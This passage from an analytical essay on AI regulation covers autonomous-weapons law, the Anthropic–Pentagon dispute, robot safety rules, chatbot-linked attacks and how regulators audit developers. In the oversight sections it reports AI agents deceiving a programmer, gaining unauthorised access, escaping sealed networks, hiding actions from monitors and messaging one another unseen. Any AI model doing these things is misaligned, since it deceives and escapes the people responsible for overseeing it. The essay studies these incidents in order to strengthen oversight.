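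The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would turn such precautions into specific duties. It would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people directly, and would restrict the rest. A weapon can recognise a radar by its signal, but a person carrying a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer, or a soldier trying to surrender. The ban on targeting people is easier to draft than the ban on unpredictable weapons, because "unpredictable" has no obvious cutoff. A weapon that behaves predictably at sea may not do so in a crowded street.

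Humanitarian law also applies to weapons research. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states, when studying or developing a new weapon, to check whether its use would be unlawful. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its armed forces carry out similar reviews. No state has to publish the results, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough a review was.

Enforcement after an attack is weak too, because each state mostly investigates its own forces. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but a commander whose drone misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier has not deliberately attacked civilians. Unless prosecutors can show that the commander knew such a mistake was likely, they may be unable to convict anyone.

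### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Campaigners wanted a mandate to complete negotiations within one year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published before the meeting.

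The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". If the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, governments would still have to adopt and ratify it.

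About 100 states wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of them could block a mandate. Russia also raised procedural objections that forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Ukraine, which Russia is attacking with drones, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

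In earlier rounds of talks, American and Russian diplomats argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. American officials have also said that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Armies have a practical reason to want drones that pick their own targets, because these can keep operating when an enemy jams the radio link that a remotely piloted drone needs.

The legal argument is only partly convincing. Existing law forbids using a drone to attack a civilian bus, but it does not specify how long a drone may search for targets unsupervised, or whether those targets may include people. The military motive is harder to counter, and it explains why states that expect to fight are reluctant to give up these weapons.

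Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, and campaigners against landmines succeeded by going outside the convention in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five of Russia's neighbours decided to leave it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might bind mainly the states least likely to use them. Compliance would also be hard to check, since a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that does not.

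### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has had its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The January 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), covers development as well as use, and includes measures to make failures less likely and less harmful. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them.

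The Pentagon has therefore used approval regulation at the research stage for years. This kind of regulation suits weapons better than general-purpose models, because a weapon has a defined purpose. According to Breaking Defense, an American military news site, the 2023 revision added a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to help them, but no major new limits.

President Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. He did so in memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect soldiers and allies if the update shortened testing or reduced human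 judgement. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so some of the 2023 requirements may no longer apply.

A yearly review makes sense for technology that changes this quickly. The weakness is that the Pentagon writes the directive, interprets "appropriate" and decides whether its own programmes comply. Congress can ask questions or pass a law, but no independent regulator can refuse approval.

The directive's definitions also need attention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international bodies have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* criticises people for using several narrower terms interchangeably. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the software connecting sensors, decisions and weapons should itself count as a weapon system.

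A person can approve every strike without judging any of them. If a language model ranks 1,000 possible targets overnight and an officer spends 20 seconds approving each one, the officer finishes the list in about five and a half hours. The model has then done most of the selecting, even though no weapon has selected and attacked a target by itself.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, also tried to limit American autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the two sides were negotiating a $200 million contract.

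After the talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. They also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these actions and calls the official record justifying them "slim".

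Anthropic argued that AI models were too unreliable to use safely in autonomous weapons and that the government was punishing it for its opinions. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not constrain military action and that Anthropic's restrictions might disable military systems during an operation. The dispute then split into two cases because the Pentagon had used two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) identifies in a court brief as 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

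Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). She had earlier pointed out that if the Pentagon was worried about Claude, it could simply stop using it.

The company lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the statute concerned the company's conduct, not its motives. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the contract allowed. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon may therefore remove Claude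 from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

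Neither ruling decides whether an AI model may choose human targets. The Pentagon reasonably argues that an elected government, not a company, should set the rules of war. But Congress has not set a specific rule on this question, and a company can decline to sell a product for one purpose without taking command of the army. A contract could address the judges' practical concern by giving the Pentagon a fixed, tested copy of the model and the right to approve changes.

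Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that its ruling would discourage developers from building in safeguards. Their concern is plausible, since the majority relied partly on the fact that Claude refuses some tasks, as almost every commercial chatbot does. A supplier's restrictions are also a poor substitute for law, because a customer can escape them by finding a less restrictive supplier.

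### Robots and product safety law

Civilian robots fall under product safety law, which assumes that a product should not hurt anyone. A manufacturer lists the ways its machine could cause injury, such as crushing, cutting or burning. It removes the hazards it can through design, adds guards against others, and warns users about the rest. In the EU, the manufacturer then declares that the machine meets the legal requirements, usually without an outside inspection. National authorities can order an unsafe machine off the market.

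The United States has no general approval system for robots either. Employers must keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that could kill or seriously harm workers, but a robot that improvises may create a hazard nobody has recognised yet. A federal commission can also seek recalls of dangerous consumer products.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, includes rules for machines that learn. The manufacturer must assess hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour develops after sale. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and area of movement, and it must withstand foreseeable attacks by third parties. If a self-evolving machine-learning component performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping a blade, an outside body must assess it.

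A robot directed by a general-purpose model may avoid that outside assessment, because its maker can let the model plan the work and give the safety function to a conventional sensor and switch. A model whose parameters stay fixed after sale is also arguably not "self-evolving", even if nobody can list everything it might do. The term "defined task" sets little limit if the manufacturer advertises a robot that will do whatever its owner asks.

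Perlo and colleagues conclude that current robot rules are poorly suited to autonomous systems that learn, because safety testing assumes that a system's behaviour stays the same. They also criticise the overlap between the EU's AI Act and its machinery rules for creating "confusing and tangled requirements". They recommend compulsory testing and certification, and more research into robot safety.

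Testing for known hazards works well for a factory arm that repeats one movement behind a fence, but less well for a household robot, which faces far more varied situations. Suppose the robot had to handle only 100 objects, 50 instructions, 40 room layouts and 10 positions for the people nearby. That makes 2 million combinations. At a minute each, one robot would need almost four years to try them all, and the next update to its model could make the results obsolete. Testers would take a sample instead, but a sample is much more likely to include common faults than rare ones.

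Physical limits offer more protection than tests of the model. A robot whose motors are too weak to crush a hand cannot do so, whatever commands its model sends. A separate controller can also cut the power when someone comes too close, provided the model cannot override it. These measures cover the known hazards of a moving machine, and inspectors know how to check them. Limiting motor strength suits some jobs better than others, since a robot that moves pallets needs enough force to break a foot.

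Limits on force and speed do not cover a harmful choice of task. A gentle, slow robot can still hand a toddler a bottle of drain cleaner. Perlo and colleagues describe how a model that combines vision, language and movement can misidentify an object and then produce a plausible but dangerous plan involving it.

Tests for known hazards can justify approving the robot's body, but not everything its model may make it do. A regulator could narrow the problem by approving the robot only for listed tasks and requiring its controller to block others. The manufacturer would have to repeat the relevant tests after each significant model update. Limiting the tasks would make the robot less versatile and therefore less valuable, at least until there was more evidence that it could be trusted with other tasks.

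The Machinery Regulation also excludes machines built for research and temporary use in a laboratory. Workplace safety law still protects the staff there, but an experimental robot can spend years learning new tasks before any product inspector examines it.

### Chatbots and violent users

Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) lists several cases since 2025 in which attackers allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare:

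- a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck, and killed himself, in Las Vegas;
- a teenager who stabbed people at a school in Finland;
- the defendant in a mass shooting at Florida State University, who, according to chat logs the magazine obtained, received tactical advice just before the attack;
- an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, six of them at her former school.

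*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites an older case involving a different chatbot. A user was planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and his AI companion told him "we have to find a way". They exchanged thousands of messages.

These cases show that violent people talk to chatbots, but not how many would have attacked anyway. Threat-assessment experts told Mother Jones that a chatbot makes it much easier than ordinary internet use does to move from violent thoughts to action, though this is a professional judgement rather than a measurement. There is some evidence that long conversations weaken a model's resistance. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations of people who had suffered delusions and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 discouraged violence less often when it was given more of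 the earlier conversation.

The Tumbler Ridge mass shooting has produced the most litigation. OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and staff reviewed it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders overruled it. OpenAI closed the account, but the shooter opened another.

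Families filed seven suits in April 2026, and teachers and students filed more on 2 September. British Columbia also sued on 21 September, alleging negligence and unsafe design, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). The courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

OpenAI told CBS News that it had considered a referral in 2025 but had seen no credible risk of serious physical harm (*OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police, and the company says it has since improved how it escalates threats. It also denies an allegation in the September suits that its chief global affairs officer took part in the original decision.

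### A duty to warn the police

British Columbia is seeking money and has also asked the court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Such an order could require the company to call the police, a decision now left to its discretion.

A 1976 ruling on therapists offers a precedent. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them or the police. In the EU, the Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, though it is open to dispute whether a chatbot is a hosting service. American privacy law generally lets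 online services disclose messages in an emergency but does not require them to.

The main privacy objection to a duty to warn is that companies can only report conversations they have examined, so the duty would encourage them to examine more, including those of novelists, abuse victims and people frightened by their own thoughts. Some of these people would stop confiding in a chatbot that might otherwise have talked them out of violence or sent them to a doctor. A report could also lead to a police visit, which can be dangerous for someone who is mentally ill.

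False alarms are the other difficulty, because attackers are extremely rare. The share of flagged users who are really planning an attack is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where b is the proportion of users planning an attack, s is the proportion of those that the software flags, and f is the proportion of everyone else that it flags by mistake. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in September 2025, according to Archiwaranguprok and colleagues. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack in a given year, and that the software flags 90% of them and only 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations, and correctly keep 80% of the real cases and dismiss 99% of the false ones. Apart from the number of users, these figures are invented.

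| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning one |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 800 | About 800 million |
| Flagged by software | 720 | About 800,000 |
| Still suspected after human review | 576 | About 8,000 |

Fewer than one in 1,000 of the people flagged by the software are real threats, so sending every flag to the police would be useless. Among the people still flagged after review, about one in 15 is a real threat. Many police forces would want to know about a group in which one person in 15 was planning an attack, though the other 14 would have good reason to object to being reported. The reviewers would have to read about 2,200 conversations a day, which a large company could afford.

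The result depends heavily on what share of false alarms the reviewers dismiss. They may not manage 99%, because the conversations that reach them already look alarming. If they dismissed only 90%, there would be about 80,000 mistaken reports a year, or 139 for every real one.

The risk of false alarms is a strong argument against automatic reporting, but a much weaker defence of what OpenAI allegedly did in 2025. By then its software had flagged the account and staff had read the conversations. If the plaintiffs are right, those staff also wanted to call the police. A duty to report that began only after such a review would require no additional surveillance. The company would have to report a threat that its trained reviewers judged credible, and record its reasons in writing whenever it decided against a report they had recommended.

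It is uncertain whether a call would have prevented the attack. The police had previously held the shooter under a mental health law, and the lawsuits allege that the authorities had temporarily removed guns from her home. An officer who knew this history might have taken a report about gun violence very seriously, but the history also shows that officials can know about a danger and still not end it.

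A company could escape a narrow duty by reviewing fewer conversations. Lawmakers might therefore need to set a minimum level of review, which would bring back part of the privacy problem. They could limit the intrusion by requiring that software search only for signs of a planned attack, and by barring companies from using what reviewers read for any other purpose.

### Why a single rule on violence would fail

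A simple rule such as "no AI system may cause injury" would outlaw every autonomous weapon that works as intended, including one that hits only lawful targets. Some people want that result, but legislatures should not make that decision about war by accident in a general AI safety law. The rule would add little to robot manufacturers' existing duty to make safe machines, and would not specify how much testing is enough. It would not cover the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because a person fired the gun.

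A rule based on intention would fail in a different way. A commander who launches a weapon intends to use force, so the legal questions are whether the target was lawful and who was responsible for checking. Nobody intends a robot's accident, so it is more useful to examine the robot's design and testing. In a chatbot case, the user has the violent intention and is already covered by criminal law. The open question is what the company should do once it knows about that intention.

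These rules will still leave some gaps. If an owner jailbreaks a household robot and sends it to attack a neighbour, the owner has committed assault, but the robot may have passed every safety test. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect machines against foreseeable attacks by third parties, and a manufacturer could argue that the owner is not a third party. A court might disagree, but the regulation would be better if it explicitly covered owners, since they have the easiest access to the machine.

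## How would a regulator check what a developer does?

Every rule on AI development depends on information held on the developer's own computers, including the training data, the unreleased models and the logs of what its agents did. The developer decides who else may see this information, and may not understand it itself. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July.

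Outsiders who do get access often publish on the company's terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its account of the results. A regulator that wants to know more than a company chooses to disclose needs other sources, and those sources need funding.

### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

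A regulator would naturally start with a company's own safety framework, because California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to have one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades 12 of these documents against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses 65 weighted criteria, grouped under four equally weighted headings. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% if it covers the point thinly, and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

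Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best answer any competitor gave on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

| Heading | Median | Best answers combined | One of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | No company commits to a process for finding unfamiliar kinds of risk |
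| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | No company says what probability of severe harm it would accept |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | Measures against loss of control have a median score of 6% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | Seven of the 12 score 0% on involving internal auditors |

The 6% score matters most for self-directed AI behaviour. These companies mostly describe research they are doing or hope to do, where other industries would describe a safeguard. All 12 companies also scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

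The ranking deserves less weight than the gaps. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a terse document scores badly. A company can also promise more than it does, as xAI did when it said it would share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The study scored Meta a point above Google DeepMind, whereas another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic has also rewritten its framework since the study, in February 2026.

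Vague wording is a problem because a company that says it "may" pause training after a bad test result keeps its word whether or not it pauses.

### Independent audits in Illinois and California

Audits in Illinois will show how much an auditor can do with such documents. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement does not apply until 1 January 2028.

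The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before the signature, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire a third party with proven technical competence to audit them each year. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted copies of what the company has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

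In its report, the auditor must give a view on whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must also explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

An auditor can therefore certify that a company followed its plan without establishing whether the system is safe, which is what the public wants to know. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a hacking test on every model before using it internally, and sets the pass mark itself. The auditor confirms that staff ran the test on time, that the model passed and that the right executive signed the form. A month later, an agent running on that model breaks into a supplier's server. The audit was accurate, but the test was too easy, and the auditor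 had not been asked to assess its difficulty.

Compliance is still worth checking. Without an audit, nobody outside the company would know whether the test took place, and a firm that expects an auditor has a reason to keep proper records. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, which is accurate as long as "verification" is taken to mean verification of compliance.

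Auditors struggle to find rare events by random sampling. In July 2026 Anthropic found three incidents of unauthorised access among 141,006 test runs. If each incident occupied one run, an auditor who drew 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read roughly 89,000 runs. A targeted search is much more likely to find them, but the auditor then depends on search tools and labels that the company has probably built.

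The state may see less than the auditor. The engrossed text lets the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency request the report, but the company can redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The company has to describe and justify each redaction. Giving officials the full report would be better, since the text already exempts unredacted copies they hold from public records requests.

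Two California bills dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get some protection against injury lawsuits. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. As introduced, neither bill required developers to be audited.

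SB 813 carries more risk than AB 1405. If a certificate helps a company in court, the company has an incentive to look for the certifier who grants it most easily. A register like AB 1405's would make bad auditors easier to identify. It would also complement the Illinois law, which requires auditors to be competent but does not provide for a list of approved ones.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

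In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay its auditor. The engrossed bill prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other, and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result. These precautions are sensible, but the auditor will still want to be hired again next year. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need such an audit, so losing one client could mean losing a large part of the market.

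Financial auditing has faced the same conflict of interest. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts that Andersen had approved. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors and barring audit firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, though those companies still pay for the audits.

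AI companies are already repeating the older mistake. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (an outsider who works inside the company) and will pay it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should embed in a company with which they have other significant business. It is unclear whether the joint business group would count as a "financial interest" under the Illinois bill, because the engrossed text does not define the term.

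An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that changing who pays auditors changes what they report. Esther Duflo and other economists ran it with firms that audit factories' pollution. Some factories picked and paid their own auditors, as usual. Others were assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

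The effect might be smaller for AI audits, because a judgement about a company's internal controls is harder to recheck than a smokestack reading. But Illinois could copy the arrangement fairly cheaply. Its agency will already be charging large developers for the cost of administering the Act, so it could collect the audit fee the same way and assign the auditor itself.

### Government testing and the case of Mythos 5.1

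Public laboratories avoid the problem of payment because taxpayers fund them. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart at NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), often test models before release. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that it had worked with both institutes, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates.

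Such tests can reveal things the developer has missed, as AISI's did when Mythos 5 tried to deceive a programmer. A government laboratory may also be able to use classified knowledge of how real attackers work. But a test before release comes too late to prevent harm during training, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

The greater weakness is that the developer can refuse access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Similar American organisations got access. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release testing. The British government replied that AISI still works closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

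Nobody has publicly explained the decision. Some British officials suspect that Washington asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* notes that this is unconfirmed and that Anthropic declined to comment. The suspicion is plausible, since the American government had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June. Anthropic may also have had its own reason to withhold the model, having learned weeks earlier that AISI's tests could embarrass it. Either explanation fits the public evidence, and in both cases AISI had no legal power to insist on access.

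CAISI also depends on goodwill. The Commerce Department created it without a specific statute, so a later administration could reshape or close it. Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, an opinion piece from October 2025, called for Congress to formally authorise the centre. That would make it harder to abolish, but developers could still refuse testing unless Congress also made it compulsory.

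### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model shows little about how the company trained it or what its staff chose to overlook. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring outside evaluators into their companies with roughly the access of an employee. By early December, Anthropic had largely done so for one evaluator, while OpenAI had offered narrower access.

Six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of the company's own risk teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues and has given up the right to block what they publish. Anthropic can still remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, but METR can tell readers what kind of information is missing. Other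 evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, carries out narrow reviews and needs permission to publish.

Before the pledge, OpenAI had run a small trial to which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The two researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every fault in its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. The public received a broad summary of the 61-page report that went to OpenAI.

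On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks for a score.
- Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended.
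- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The terms differ considerably from Anthropic's.

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people, 21 July to 11 August | Code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | A summary. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. |
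| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Close to that of an employee | No approval needed. METR may describe what Anthropic removes. |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |

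Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

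Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish from conversations. If an engineer mentions that someone switched a monitor off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo proves it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal, but not what the engineer said.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, as the AI blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the agreements but rightly concludes that they fall well short of Sam Altman's pledge. The agreements could still produce valuable findings, as the summer trial did with only two people. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A possible takeover is another commercial tie that an evaluator's readers should know about.

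Even Anthropic's arrangement is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, but Krell notes that large banks get teams of examiners backed by decades of practice. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after the summer's incidents. Six people working full time would need more than 650 years to read them at one a minute, so they have to rely on AI tools to choose what to read.

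Embedded evaluators can find a fault and publish it, but they cannot make the company stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose eventually giving an outside supervisor that power, first by contract and then by law. They point out that banking supervision also began with the banks' agreement before statutes made it binding. The comparison gives some reason for hope, but companies could also keep the scheme voluntary for as long as that suits them.

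### Inspectors with a right of entry

A government inspector, unlike an embedded evaluator, has a legal right to be on site. American nuclear regulators, for instance, station inspectors at power plants. The European Commission can already demand documents and examine AI models, but its powers over unreleased models are weak.

Inspectors could check physical facts that a written report may get wrong. They could test whether a network is sealed by running a harmless program inside it and seeing whether it can reach an outside server. This would probably have caught the tests in which Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake. It might well have missed the way out that OpenAI's agents found, because a simple program would not search for weaknesses as those agents did.

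An inspector also sees only what is true on the day of the visit. Surprise visits help, although in the United States a company can usually refuse to admit an inspector who has no warrant. The Supreme Court decided this for workplace safety inspections in 1978, but set a lower standard for these warrants than for criminal search warrants. Staffing is a harder problem because a regulator would have to hire people whom AI companies pay very well. Fees on developers, like those in Illinois, could cover part of the cost.

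### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem long before an inspector could. Some OpenAI staff had complained about lax security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. They told senior leaders and the board. Some of the details became public only after OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

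The Illinois Act would protect some employees who take such warnings to the government. Under the engrossed text, a developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling state or federal officials about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. The employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and normally inform their directors every quarter. The state's general whistleblower law still covers other employees.

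The list of protected recipients includes officials and certain people inside the company, but no outside evaluators. Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. The three answered the allegations in a public letter, and OpenAI responded with a memo and a statement. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to an evaluator. A law that relies on evaluators should protect good-faith disclosures to them, at least when the company has admitted the evaluators under a confidentiality agreement.

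Whistleblowing costs the government very little because the employee bears most of the cost, in lost salary, shares and future jobs. It also works only for what people notice, so no employee could report the messages that OpenAI's agents were exchanging while nobody was reading them.

### Watching from outside

Some evidence doesn't pass through the developer. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds of trace that investigators could look for using publicly available information. They prioritise three: conversations that users post online, signs that a system is making unexpected connections or copying itself to new servers, and mismatches between what an agent tells its operator and what it does.

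These methods suit agents that act in public, because agents running on private computers leave fewer traces. An outside monitor might have spotted the public messages that one agent left during the British tests, but could not have seen the message board that OpenAI's agents used inside the company's own systems. Bollinger and colleagues accept that open sources cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Their methods have also not been tested on a confirmed case of the kind they fear most.

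They want steady funding from outside the AI industry, so that the monitors do not depend on the companies they watch, and suggest that charitable money could pay for the work to begin now. A regulator could also give monitors access to cloud providers' traffic records, which money cannot buy. The most capable agents mostly run on computers owned by a few of these providers, and the records could reveal an agent connecting to places it should not. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of detecting unexpected connections or self-copying as low for outsiders working alone, but high for those with a regulator's access to the data.

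## What happens to a developer that breaks the rules?

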